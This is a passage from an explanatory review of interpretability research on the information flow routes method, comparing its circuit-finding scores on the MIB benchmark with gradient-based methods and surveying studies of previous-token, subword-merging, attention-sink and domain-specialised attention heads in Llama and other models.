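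| Indirect objects, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The routes do worse than random circuits in three of these five cases. They are clearly better than chance on arithmetic in Llama-3.1 and on indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, the model on which Ferrando and Voita had compared them with a known circuit. For Llama-3.1, Arora and colleagues' paper on neuron circuits lists an average CMD over all five tasks of 0.59 for the routes, 0.74 for random circuits and 0.10 for EAP-IG-inputs.

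The results on CPR are similar. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for all 11 combinations. The routes average 0.40, compared with 0.27 for random circuits and 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs. The routes score below random circuits in the same three cases as on CMD, although only slightly on the hard science questions (0.24 against 0.25).

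The worst result is a CPR of 0.09 for indirect objects in Llama-3.1. A score that far below 0.25 requires negative faithfulness at some circuit sizes. At those sizes, adding edges from the routes must have pushed the model further towards the wrong name than swapping everything did, which is worse than selecting irrelevant edges. This could happen, for example, if the circuit includes components that oppose the right name but leaves out those that support it.

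The routes are also at a disadvantage on CPR, but not on CMD, because their importance scores are never negative. Edin and colleagues explain that CPR uses the signed scores that gradient-based methods produce, so those methods can leave out edges that hurt the right answer, while CMD ranks edges by absolute size. The two metrics therefore score different circuits, which is how EAP-IG-inputs can have a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on indirect objects in GPT-2 Small. The routes can't use sign to leave out harmful edges and push faithfulness above perfect. Their CPR of 0.58 and CMD of 0.42 on that task add up to 1, as they do for any curve that stays at or below perfect faithfulness.

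### A model with a known circuit

MIB also tests methods on a small model that researchers trained to use a particular circuit, so one can check directly whether a method finds that circuit, without relying on faithfulness. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random edge from the true circuit gets a higher score than a random edge from outside it. Random scores should give about 0.5.

| Method | AUROC |
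|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |

Here the routes do as well as EAP-IG-inputs, which beats them by a wide margin on every task in the previous table. This is some evidence that large contributions tend to belong to the circuit, but it is weak evidence about language models in general because it comes from one artificial model. AUROC also depends on the ranking of all edges, so a method can get a decent score even if many of its highest-ranked edges are wrong.

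### How much of the gap comes from the contrast?

MIB measures which components make the model answer two prompts differently, so leaving out heads that have the same output on both doesn't lower a circuit's score. The routes include such heads whenever their contributions are large, and their edges add to the circuit's size without making it more faithful. Ferrando and Voita didn't design the method to find what makes two answers differ, so some of the gap in scores is due to this difference in aim.

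EAP with averages gives an idea of how much the routes lose by not using the contrasting prompt's activations. It doesn't use them either, although MIB tests its circuits by swapping them in. On indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, its CMD is 0.29, compared with 0.03 for ordinary EAP, so leaving out those activations worsens the score of a gradient-based method too. But EAP with averages still beats the routes in every row of the table, and on indirect objects in Llama-3.1 it scores 0.04 against their 0.83. One remaining advantage is that its gradient starts from one answer's lead over another, whereas the routes start from the whole final vector.

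Kervadec and colleagues also found that the original importance score was poor at selecting edges, though their experiments on graph size used zeros instead of a contrasting prompt and compared all the output probabilities. This is another reason the contrast can't be the whole explanation.

The effect of earlier heads on attention probably plays a part as well. Information flow routes give a head no credit for changing a later head's match scores, which is what the S-Inhibition heads mainly do. Edin and colleagues show that even gradients underestimate this effect. Suppose a head gives two positions attention weights of 0.5 each, and both hold the value 1, so its output is 1. If one position's match score falls, softmax moves weight to the other position and the output is still 1, so the gradient for either match score is zero. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), recomputes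 the softmax at a higher temperature when it calculates gradients, which spreads the weights over more positions and preserves some of the signal. With two further changes to the gradients, GIM raises the average CPR from 1.56 to 2.13.

It is unclear why the routes do so much better on arithmetic. The task isn't simply easier for every method, because EAP with averages scores even better on indirect objects in Llama-3.1 (0.04, against 0.07 on arithmetic, where lower is better), and the routes do worse than chance there.

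A claim that the edges in a route graph produce the answer still needs a test of this kind, but MIB's result applies only to the pooled version. A fairer test of the routes would take the graph of a single prompt, keep its token positions, and swap in the contrasting values everywhere outside that graph.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the analysis of language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Arad and colleagues cite information flow routes as an example of circuit finding, but none of the entries they report uses them.

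Mondorf and colleagues did try the routes, as one of several methods whose scores they wanted to combine on the theory that each misses different things. To make the routes comparable with the other methods, they rescaled every method's scores to add up to 1 at each node, then built circuits with the greedy search. They left the routes out because they did clearly worse than EAP-IG-inputs, though the paper doesn't give the figures.

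Their final entry averaged three versions of EAP with a fourth method, which learns by training which edges the model doesn't need. On the three combinations they entered, the entry's average CPR was 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG-inputs. The average CMD was 0.03 for both, so the combined circuits performed the tasks better but didn't match the model more closely.

Another team improved the choice of edges instead of their scores. It removed edges that switched between helping and hurting from one sample of prompts to another. This gave some of the best CMD scores in the competition, including 0.01 for indirect objects in Qwen-2.5, but on multiple choice in Llama-3.1 the team did worse than EAP-IG-inputs (0.45 against 0.14). The routes can't use this filter as it stands, because importances have no sign.

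The third team's method, Isolating Path Effects, is more similar to information flow routes because it scores whole paths from the input to the output. However, it scores them by intervention, either removing a path's effect or replacing it with the path's effect on the contrasting prompt. It did very well on the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, with a CMD of 0.02, but poorly on the same task in Qwen-2.5, with a CMD of 0.57. A method can therefore trace complete paths and use the contrasting prompt but still find a poor circuit.

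### Newer methods and newer tests

Later comparisons contain no new scores for the routes. Arora and colleagues took theirs from MIB's original results, and Edin and colleagues list figures identical to MIB's. The leading methods have since increased their lead over the routes. Arora and colleagues' own method, relevance patching, changes the rules for computing gradients and had the best CMD on three of the five Llama-3.1 tasks.

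By September 2026, the method from *Matryoshka attribution* led MIB's public leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns to rank components by training. At each step it picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly the components with the highest scores, moves the rest towards their contrasting values, and adjusts the scores so that the model does better on the original answer. This comes close to optimising the benchmark directly, which the information flow routes method does not do.

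Such a high score has a drawback in an explanation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that on indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, this method's circuits prefer the right name much more strongly than the model does. This raises their CPR but worsens their CMD. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, JuntaLearner, patches sets of heads together during training, and it had a better CMD on MIB's public test data than the leader's published circuits.

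Researchers can still run such tests with *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library for finding and testing circuits that includes a version of information flow routes called "eap-ifr". Seth and colleagues class it as a research method and have validated it only on indirect objects in GPT-2. They also list it among the methods that need a contrasting prompt. The original needs none, which is its main practical advantage, so a user of the library without contrasting prompts would have to choose another method.

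CircuitKIT can test a circuit with several kinds of ablation, because earlier research found that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods. The routes' poor results with swapped activations therefore don't show how they would compare with EAP when the test replaces activations with averages or zeros.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose two further measures that would help test for the routes' particular weakness. "Kill" is the damage from swapping out the circuit, as a share of the damage from swapping out every candidate component. "Net" is kill minus the average damage that the same swap does to other tasks. If removing a circuit causes 90% of the possible damage on the indirect-object task and an average of 60% on four other tasks, its kill score is 0.9 and its net score is 0.3. A circuit full of general-purpose heads could therefore have a high kill score and a low net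 score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues didn't include information flow routes in their comparison.

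## Which attention heads matter for almost every prediction?

Ferrando and Voita ran Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences from C4, a large collection of web text, and two kinds of attention head stood out as important. Previous-token heads carry information from each token to the next, and subword-merging heads carry it between the pieces of a word that the tokeniser has split.

For this study, they measured shares at every node instead of following the routes of one prediction. At each token, they recorded how much each of the model's 1,024 heads contributed to the residual stream, adding up the head's sub-edges from all source positions. They did the same for the 32 feed-forward blocks, which gives 1,056 numbers per token. They also counted how often at least one of a head's sub-edges into a token's residual stream exceeded the threshold, here 0.01.

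### Previous-token heads

Ferrando and Voita call a head a previous-token head if, in at least 70% of cases, more than half of its influence comes from the preceding token. They measure influence by the contributions that the head moves. Earlier studies classified heads by their attention weights, which can give a different answer, as in this invented example:

| Source token | Attention weight | Length of the vector | Weight × length | Share of the head's output |
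|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text token | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 8% |
| Previous token | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 79% |
| All others | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 13% |

This head puts most of its attention weight on the start of the text, but the previous token has the most influence on its output. (The table uses length for simplicity, whereas the method uses proximity.) Such cases are probably common. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) found that 60% of all attention in Mistral-7B goes to tokens from which heads copy almost nothing, by a broad definition that includes the first 64 positions of a text.

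Llama 2-7B has several previous-token heads, and almost all of them are by far the most important heads in their layers. This agrees with the results on the indirect-object task, where such heads were active on both kinds of sentence. It also makes sense for text in general, since "York" means something different after "New".

Ferrando and colleagues also describe previous-token heads as essential to induction heads. Induction heads continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it.

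### Subword-merging heads

GPT-2's tokeniser splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". Neither piece means much alone, so the model has to combine them at the second. Ferrando and Voita count a head as a subword-merging head if it meets three conditions:

- At later pieces of a word, it draws more than half of its influence from earlier pieces of the same word in at least 70% of cases.
- At the first piece of a word, its total influence is no more than 0.005% in at least 70% of cases.
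- It isn't a previous-token head.

Without the second and third conditions, many previous-token heads could qualify, because the previous piece of a word is often also the previous token. The second condition also means that these heads matter only inside split words, rather than for almost every prediction. They are still among the most important heads in their layers. Those layers are all in the lower part of the model.

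Researchers using other methods have found similar heads in other models. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) examined four-token words in Pythia 2.8B. One head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier tokens to the last, which attends most strongly to the first. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) looked for such heads in GPT-2's first layer without running the model, by calculating from the weights which tokens each head would match. A head that matches each token mainly with itself is unlikely to join words, because joining "sap" and "iens" requires "iens" to match "sap".

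Interventions give more direct evidence that attention does this. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports that transplanting a single early attention vector from one run into another can make the model reconstruct the first run's word instead of the second run's.

### Busy lower layers and a busy last block

Ferrando and Voita found that, at a threshold of 0.01, heads in the lower layers of Llama 2-7B are active more often than those in the upper layers. The feed-forward blocks also become less important with depth. They attribute this to the lower layers extracting general information from the input and the upper layers doing more specialised work.

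Part of the pattern may arise because each block adds to a sum that already contains everything before it. Suppose all 64 blocks added vectors of the same length in the same direction. The fourth block would supply a quarter of its node, and the last would supply 1.6%. Split equally among 32 heads, that is 0.05% each, far below the threshold. An upper head therefore has to write a longer vector than a lower one to count as active, so a low activation frequency doesn't show that it does less.

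The last feed-forward block is an exception. Its importance is very high, so it must lengthen the vector a lot just before the model scores the possible next words.

Other models may distribute the work differently among their heads. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) measured a related quantity in 67 open models. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it moves, averaged the results over a text, and calculated each head's share of the model's total.

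Maiorca and colleagues then grouped the heads into ten bands by depth. Within a model, the profiles from the two halves of the documents had a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation between models with different architectures was only 0.37. So a model's heads keep roughly the same shares from text to text, but Llama 2-7B's pattern over depth may not hold for another model. These shares aren't directly comparable with activation frequencies, because the researchers didn't divide each contribution by the size of its node.

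### A map by part of speech

Ferrando and Voita also asked whether the pattern of importance depends on the kind of word. They used an algorithm called t-SNE to plot each token's 1,056 numbers as one point on a flat map, and coloured the points by part of speech. The algorithm tries to place tokens with similar numbers close together.

Function words, such as articles and prepositions, clustered by part of speech. Content words mostly mixed in one large cluster, although verbs were somewhat apart from nouns. First and later pieces of words were clearly separate, as expected if some heads work only on later pieces. Numbers formed two clusters for the same reason, one for first digits and one for later digits.

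The points grouped more clearly by the part of speech of the input token than by that of the next token. Ferrando and Voita suggest that the lower layers process inputs in a generic way, while the upper layers, which prepare the output, depend on finer distinctions than part of speech. The comparison slightly favours the input because they took the next token from the text rather than from the model's prediction.

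A t-SNE map is good evidence that neighbouring points have similar importance patterns, but poor evidence of how much two clusters differ, because the algorithm mainly preserves close neighbours, and the size and spacing of clusters can change with its settings. Ferrando and Voita conclude from the map that one can infer a function word's part of speech rather accurately from the contributions. Training a classifier on some of the sentences and measuring its accuracy on the rest would test this directly.

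The clusters could also reflect individual words instead of grammar. "The" and "a" make up a large part of articles, and every "the" enters the model as the same vector, whereas nouns come in thousands of forms. One could check this by training the classifier without examples of "a" and testing whether it still recognises "a" as an article.

### The first full stop in a text

In one small cluster of punctuation, separate from the others, 823 of the 826 points were the first full stop in a text. At these tokens, the contributions of all heads and feed-forward blocks were near zero except in the first and last few layers. Even at a threshold of 0.01, the route graph shows little more than the residual connection carrying the vector upwards almost unchanged.

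Later tokens attend to this full stop much as they attend to the start-of-text token. Ferrando and Voita give the example of a head in layer 18 that divides its attention between the two once the full stop has appeared. This happens even when the full stop doesn't end a sentence, as with the one after "St" in "For the second game in a row, St. Thomas". Ferrando and Voita suggest studying whether this ever leads the model to generate the wrong text.

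### Attention sinks

The start-of-text token is an attention sink, meaning it receives a lot of attention but supplies little information. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when no earlier token is relevant, the unused attention can go to this token.

Ferrando and Voita cite *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) for the mechanism. In Llama 2-13B, an early feed-forward block adds a very long vector at the start-of-text token. Almost all of this vector lies in directions that have little direct effect on the scores of possible next words. It remains until the last few layers, where attention heads and feed-forward blocks erase it. When Cancedda removed these directions only at the start-of-text token, the model's predictions became clearly worse.

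Whether the full stop becomes a sink in the same way is less certain. Cancedda examined other tokens in Llama 2-13B that attract steady attention. From around layer 13, their vectors also had large components in those directions but didn't resemble the start-of-text token's vector. Cancedda concluded that the results "neither confirm nor invalidate" the idea that these tokens are additional sinks.

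Llama 2-13B was also the wrong model for testing full stops. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few entries of the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In Llama 2-13B, these appear only at the first token. In Llama 2-7B, they also appear at the first full stop or line break, whichever comes first. *House of Cards* (2024) found that putting a start-of-text token before a text removes the huge values at the first word but not at the first full stop.

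This closely matches the route graphs. In Llama 2-7B, the huge values appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. Ferrando and Voita found almost no contributions in most of these layers. From layer 3 onwards, most attention goes to the two tokens with huge values.

Sun and colleagues also showed that the model depends on these values. A typical text has four of them, two at each of two tokens. Setting all four to zero in layer 2 reduced Llama 2-7B's average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their averages over other texts made almost no difference, so they carry hardly any information about the text.

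Huge entries also distort the importance scores. Suppose the ordinary entries of a vector have a total size of 800 and the huge ones 3,200. The total is then five times what it would be without the huge entries, so a block that adds as much as usual gets only about a fifth of its usual share. A share of 0.04 would fall to 0.008 and drop out of the graph. The blocks may therefore still add something at the first full stop, even though their importances there are near zero.

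Attention sinks are common, but their location varies between models. Sun and colleagues found huge values only at the first token in GPT-2, whereas in Mistral-7B they also appear at punctuation and at words such as "and". In Oskin's more recent measurements of Mistral-7B, the first line break's vector was 712 times as long as the median token's, while the vectors of later line breaks had ordinary lengths. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that Gemma 2 models have huge values only if the input includes a start-of-text token. Gemma 3 models have them either way, but the values are much smaller without that token.

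### General-purpose heads in other models

Other models also have previous-token heads, but these may not be neatly separable from other heads. Oskin measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend in passages from four novels, excluding attention sinks, and divided that attention into twelve categories. The previous token was the largest category for 214 heads. But the median head gave only 23% of its non-sink attention to its largest category, and Oskin classed just one head as nearly pure. These results are based on attention weights, so a measure of influence might give a different count.

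*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) studied three models of 124 to 410 million parameters and found exactly one head in each that was extremely selective for the previous token. This head was in a different layer in each model. Less selective previous-token heads were common, making up 9, 9 and 14 of the 30 heads that the paper's method ranked highest in each model.

Even an obvious previous-token head may be only part of a larger mechanism. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a small four-layer model into simpler parts. One head in this model puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. The part of the query matrix responsible for this spans several heads in the same layer, and ablating it strongly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them. The heads seemed to read mostly different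 information from those tokens. Counting only heads above a fixed cut-off would miss part of this shared mechanism.

The evidence from larger recent models concerns broader groups of heads. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) examined two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters. Most of their heads rely on nearby tokens or attention sinks. A minority, almost all in the upper half of the model, retrieve information from far back in the text. Each head's retrieval score varied little between documents, which agrees with the stability Maiorca and colleagues found.

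None of these measurements shows what a model loses without a given head. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, tested this by setting the outputs of heads to zero. They found a few "universal heads" whose removal harms many tasks at once. These heads appeared in all three Llama models they tested and in two of three Qwen 2.5 models, always in the first two layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

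| Removed head (counting from 0) | Mathematics | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Layer 1, head 29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Layer 1, head 31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −8.0 | −25.8 |

With the output of head 29 in layer 1 set to zero, the model answered every problem in one set of programming tasks with the same function for testing whether a number is prime. Calling the head "universal" slightly exaggerates its role, since the model could still swear and rhyme about as well without it. As in other tests that use zeros, some of the damage may come from the zeros rather than from losing the head's contribution.

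Head 31 in layer 0 attends overwhelmingly to the start-of-text token, and Bair and colleagues suggest it may help set up the attention sink. If it copies as little from that token as most heads do, its importance in a route graph could be low, even though removing it lowered the model's score on code by 47 points. Bair and colleagues don't say what the two heads in layer 1 do, so these could be previous-token heads, subword-merging heads or something else.

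## Which components matter only for code, other languages or arithmetic?

Some attention heads in Llama 2-7B contribute very little on ordinary web text but a lot on code, arithmetic or text in languages other than English. Ferrando and Voita found them by averaging the importance of every head and feed-forward block over 1,000 sentences from each domain. They used web text from C4, source code from GitHub, addition and subtraction problems, and English, Russian, Italian and Spanish sentences from FLORES-200. FLORES-200 has the same sentences in every language, so differences between its languages can't come from the subject matter.

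Code, arithmetic and non-English text each had different most important heads. Those for addition were among the lowest-scoring heads on web text. Addition and subtraction shared most of their important heads, but several heads were active for only one of the two. Ferrando and Voita think this specialisation might be part of how the model reasons, but they left that for others to test. They found heads for non-English text in general but none for Russian, Italian or Spanish alone. They say the model probably saw too little text in each language to develop dedicated heads.

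The last feed-forward block, which is very important on web text, mattered much less for non-English text. For addition and subtraction, the importance of feed-forward blocks fell to zero in some layers. This may only mean that these blocks shortened the residual stream vector.

### Reading a head's weights as words

As a second line of evidence, Ferrando and Voita looked at what the specialised heads can write. A head multiplies each source vector x by its value-output matrix. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate channels, at most 128 per head in Llama 2-7B:

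head's output for x = (x · u₁)σ₁v₁ + (x · u₂)σ₂v₂ + …

Each channel takes the dot product of x and an input direction u, multiplies it by a fixed strength σ, and writes an output direction v scaled by the result. For example, if x · u is 1.5 and σ is 2, the channel writes 3v, which the head then multiplies by its attention weight. Multiplying v by the model's output matrix gives a score for every vocabulary entry, and the highest-scoring entries are the words the channel promotes.

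| Head | Active on | Top entries of some channels |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 19, head 17 | code | "return", "returns", "returned"; "function", "functions" |
| Layer 17, head 25 | code | "iOS", "Xcode", "iPhone"; "java", "JVM"; "android", "apk" |
| Layer 23, head 6 | non-English text | Cyrillic, Chinese and Japanese characters; "immagini", "tout", "pour" |
| Layer 13, head 17 | non-English text | "Indones", "Malays", "£"; "Queensland", "Sydney" |

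The first three heads fit their domains well. The fourth is less convincing, since "Queensland" and "Sydney" are common in English text. The table covers only two to four channels per head, so it leaves out most of what these heads can write.

The signs of u and v are also ambiguous, because reversing both leaves the matrix unchanged. If x · u is negative, the head writes the opposite of v, so a list of "return" words could show what the head suppresses. One has to check the sign of x · u on real text to find out.

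A head can also be important without writing recognisable words. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) converted the average outputs of two heads in Gemma-3-4B into vocabulary entries. One head helps set the language of a translation, and its top entries were "French", "à" and "Quebec" for French and "Tanzania" and "Kenya" for Swahili. The other helps preserve the sentence's meaning, and its entries were a jumble of scripts that included "Pérez" and "Pokémon". Removing heads of this second type from the larger Gemma-3-12B badly damaged translation.

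### What a high average can hide

A head with high average importance on arithmetic might respond to digits or to the wording of the problems without helping to compute the answer.

Tokenisation can also make a head look specialised when it isn't. Suppose a head joins the pieces of split words, with an importance of 0.03 at later pieces and 0 elsewhere. If later pieces make up 20% of English tokens and 60% of Russian ones, the head's average importance is 0.006 for English and 0.018 for Russian. Ferrando and Voita's charts show heads for the special domains only if their average exceeds 0.015, so this head would appear for Russian and not for English, although it does the same job in both. This probably doesn't explain the two non-English heads in the table, because the subword-merging heads they identified are all in the lower layers.

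Input length also affects which components matter. In a short arithmetic problem, most positions have few earlier tokens to attend to, so heads that draw on distant text contribute little.

Researchers could settle the question by ablation. They would remove a domain's leading heads, measure the damage in that domain and the others, and compare it with the damage from removing the same number of heads with equal overall contributions. Ferrando and Voita didn't do this, and nobody seems to have published an ablation of the heads they found. Other researchers have run similar tests on heads selected by other methods.

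### Removing the arithmetic heads

In the closest test, *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) applied path patching to the same model, Llama 2-7B. The contrasting prompts kept the numbers and the wording but removed the operation, as in "42 nothing 34 is equal to". A head that responds only to digits should behave much the same on both prompts, so this contrast deals with one of the objections above.

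Fewer than 5% of the heads had a notable effect, and most of these were in layers 12 to 17. Patching the strongest, head 22 in layer 12, lowered the score of the right answer by 14%. Some of the heads attend mainly to the numbers and others to the operator. The feed-forward blocks after layer 17 then gradually raise the score of the right answer.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top heads with averages from the contrasting prompts, accuracy fell by around 70%. Removing random heads changed it by no more than about 2%. On SVAMP, a separate set of word problems, accuracy fell from 34.7% to 11.8%. Llama 2-7B's arithmetic therefore depends on a small group of heads. It is unclear whether these are the arithmetic heads that Ferrando and Voita found, because those are shown only in a chart.

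These ablations don't show that the heads are specific to arithmetic, since a model that had lost its general abilities would also fail at sums. Bair and colleagues, whose work on universal heads came up earlier, tested this in newer models. They switched off many random subsets of heads, measured accuracy each time, and used regression to estimate each head's effect. They then set the outputs of the top five heads for a task to zero, after excluding universal heads. The numbers are changes in percentage points:

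| Model | Heads removed | Same task | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | five for mathematics | −40.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | five for mathematics | −60.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | five for code | −11.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | five for code | −34.9 | −3.7 |

The mathematics result is strong evidence of specialisation. Bair and colleagues chose the heads using word problems that require a written solution, yet removing them from Llama 3.1 8B also lowered its score by 60.2 points on a multiple-choice test of bare sums, so a shared format can't explain the effect. Removing just two of these heads caused most of the drop. Earlier work had found that one attends mainly to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

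The case for code is weaker. Both code tests require the model to write a program, while all the general tests are multiple-choice, so some of the difference could come from the format. Bair and colleagues found that format matters in smaller models. Removing one head from Llama 3.2 1B or 3B reduced accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice knowledge questions to about chance but left other general abilities intact. *ALPS* (2025) found a distinct pattern for mathematics, but the most sensitive heads for code and for general text overlapped noticeably, perhaps because the code datasets contain many instructions in ordinary language. This overlap conflicts with Ferrando and Voita's clean separation of code from other text.

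Performance was poor when Bair and colleagues kept the heads specialised for a task but removed most of the others, so a model needs more than its specialised heads. Simple sums seem to need fewer components. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that six heads, together with all the feed-forward blocks, reproduce Llama 3 8B's addition with a faithfulness of 0.97. *All for One* (2025) reports that removing nearly 60 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 of the same model, where information about the numbers reaches the last token, preserves 95% accuracy.

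### Are there separate heads for addition and subtraction?

Probably few components matter only for code, other languages or arithmetic, at least among the heads that act directly on the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the key heads for addition and subtraction in Llama 2-7B were almost the same and differed mainly in the size of their effects. Multiplication and division involved more heads. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* reports that multiplication also needs more heads in Llama 3 8B, with 20 required to reach a faithfulness of 0.90, compared with six each for addition, subtraction and division.

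A cut-off can make a head look specific to one operation when it is almost as important for another. If a chart starts at 0.015, a head with an average importance of 0.016 on addition and 0.014 on subtraction would appear only for addition. Some of the heads that Ferrando and Voita saw for only one operation may be like this.

The model still has to distinguish "plus" from "minus", but the same heads can carry either, much as the greater-than heads carry different start years. Zhang and colleagues measured only each head's direct effect at the last token, so they could have missed a head that works earlier in the prompt and on only one operation.

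### One language or many?

Later work partly contradicts the finding that no head is specific to one language. In *Focusing on Language*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) used gradients to estimate how much removing each head would worsen a model's predictions of text in a given language. They removed the top 2% of heads for each language, except those that were important for all languages, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better.

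| Model and language | Intact model | Random heads removed | That language's heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B, Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
| Aya-23-8B, English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 |
| Mistral-7B, Thai | 4.35 | 4.36 | 7.70 |

For almost every language, switching off its own heads did the most damage. But Liu and colleagues chose each set of heads for its estimated effect on that language, so this would also happen if heads differed only by degree. The heads can also be used to control the output language. Mistral-7B summarised only 35% of Vietnamese articles in Vietnamese, and often used English instead. Switching off 5% of its heads, chosen for their importance to English, made it use Vietnamese every time.

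*Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (Naufil, 2026) also reports heads that affect only English or only Hindi, but the evidence is much weaker. Naufil masked 384 heads of Aya-23-8B one at a time and tested the model on 500 questions per language each time, so some heads would seem to affect only one language by chance.

Research on translation, by contrast, supports the view that models use the same attention heads for different languages. Lasnier and colleagues gave models a few example translations followed by a new sentence. To find the heads that set the output language, they patched activations between these prompts and ones with examples in a mixture of languages. To find the heads that preserve meaning, they replaced the example translations with unrelated sentences in the target language. They did this for translation between English and ten other languages.

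The two groups of heads hardly overlapped, and each group was largely the same for all 20 directions. When Lasnier and colleagues removed 1% of Gemma-3-12B's heads, all from the first group, the model could no longer write in the requested language and mixed several languages within a sentence. It could still write in English, which seems to be its default. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) likewise found that translation uses mostly the same heads across language pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B, though Hebrew and Hindi differed more from the rest.

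These shared heads carry different content for different languages. Lasnier and colleagues compared the average output of the top language head across translation directions. The outputs were very similar for directions with the same target language, but for directions with different target languages they were mostly no more similar to each other than to the head's output on unrelated text. Average importance doesn't measure these differences, so Ferrando and Voita's result is compatible with a model that distinguishes the languages well.

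Lasnier and colleagues also ran their test on Llama 2-7B and named eight of its heads as language or translation heads. These eight include neither of the two non-English heads in Ferrando and Voita's table. However, Lasnier and colleagues named only heads that earlier studies had also found, so the comparison is incomplete. A head could contribute to reading non-English text without being needed for translation.

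### How specialised heads appear during training

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) used information flow routes to study how the heads and feed-forward blocks of OLMo-7B specialise during training, for facts instead of domains. Its 160 facts cover ten relations, such as a country's capital or a film's director, in sentences like "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". The paper examined 40 snapshots, taken after 20 to 838 billion tokens of training, and the final model, trained on about 2.7 trillion.

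For every token of every sentence, they extracted the routes and noted which heads were in them. They then gave each head the first role in this table for which it was active more than 10% of the time:

| Role | Tokens considered | Heads at the start | Heads at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | all tokens of all sentences | 94 | 233 |
| Entity | subjects and answers | 0 | 13 |
| Relation-answer | answers for one relation | 8 | 78 |
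| Fact-answer | the answer for one fact | 11 | 99 |
| Deactivated | none of the above | 911 | 601 |

(The figures for entity and deactivated heads follow from Hakimi and colleagues' totals.) The share of active heads rose from 11% to 41%. General heads dominated early, and most specialised heads appeared later.

Heads often changed roles. Many went from deactivated to specialised, especially to the fact-answer role, and many changed back. General heads were more stable, and those that changed tended to become relation-answer heads. Specialised heads that switched to another active role tended to become more general, but new specialised heads appeared faster than old ones left. Heads in layers 10 to 18 switched least.

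The model took longer to learn the names of people than places and the other simple answers. It first reached 80% accuracy on names at the fourteenth snapshot, compared with the fifth for the other group. Names were much rarer in the training data. Each person or work appeared about 2,000 times on average, compared with 92,000 times for each entry in the other group. Questions about names also involved more heads in the middle layers, and more switching among them.

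The role labels are less precise than they sound. If a head were active only at the answer in every seven-token sentence, it would be active at 14% of those tokens and would still count as general. Each relation has only 12 to 20 facts. If the answers are single tokens, a fact-answer head can be active for only one fact in a relation, or two in the largest, because any more would put it above 10% for the relation as a whole. A small change in one contribution could therefore move a head in or out of this role.

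This may explain some of the turnover. Hakimi and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of heads by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. For fact-answer heads, the overlap between the final model and the snapshot before it was only 0.2. Two sets of 99 heads with that overlap would have 33 in common. But more than two-thirds of the training took place between the two snapshots, so the low overlap doesn't show that heads were still changing quickly at the end. Hakimi and colleagues tried other thresholds within a reasonable range and found the same overall trends. They didn't ablate any heads, because doing so for 40 snapshots would have taken too much computation.

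The feed-forward blocks changed much less. All 32 contributed to the answers, and most were general, even though Hakimi and colleagues raised the threshold for them from 10% to 90%. Around the seventh and eighth snapshots, when accuracy passed 80%, many general blocks became relation-answer blocks. Few became more specialised than that, and those that did usually became general again. From the middle layers upwards, the blocks hardly changed roles. Hakimi and colleagues caution that this stability may come partly from the size of the blocks. Each contains thousands of neurons, and it will look general if different neurons handle different facts.

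## What can a user see with the interactive tools?

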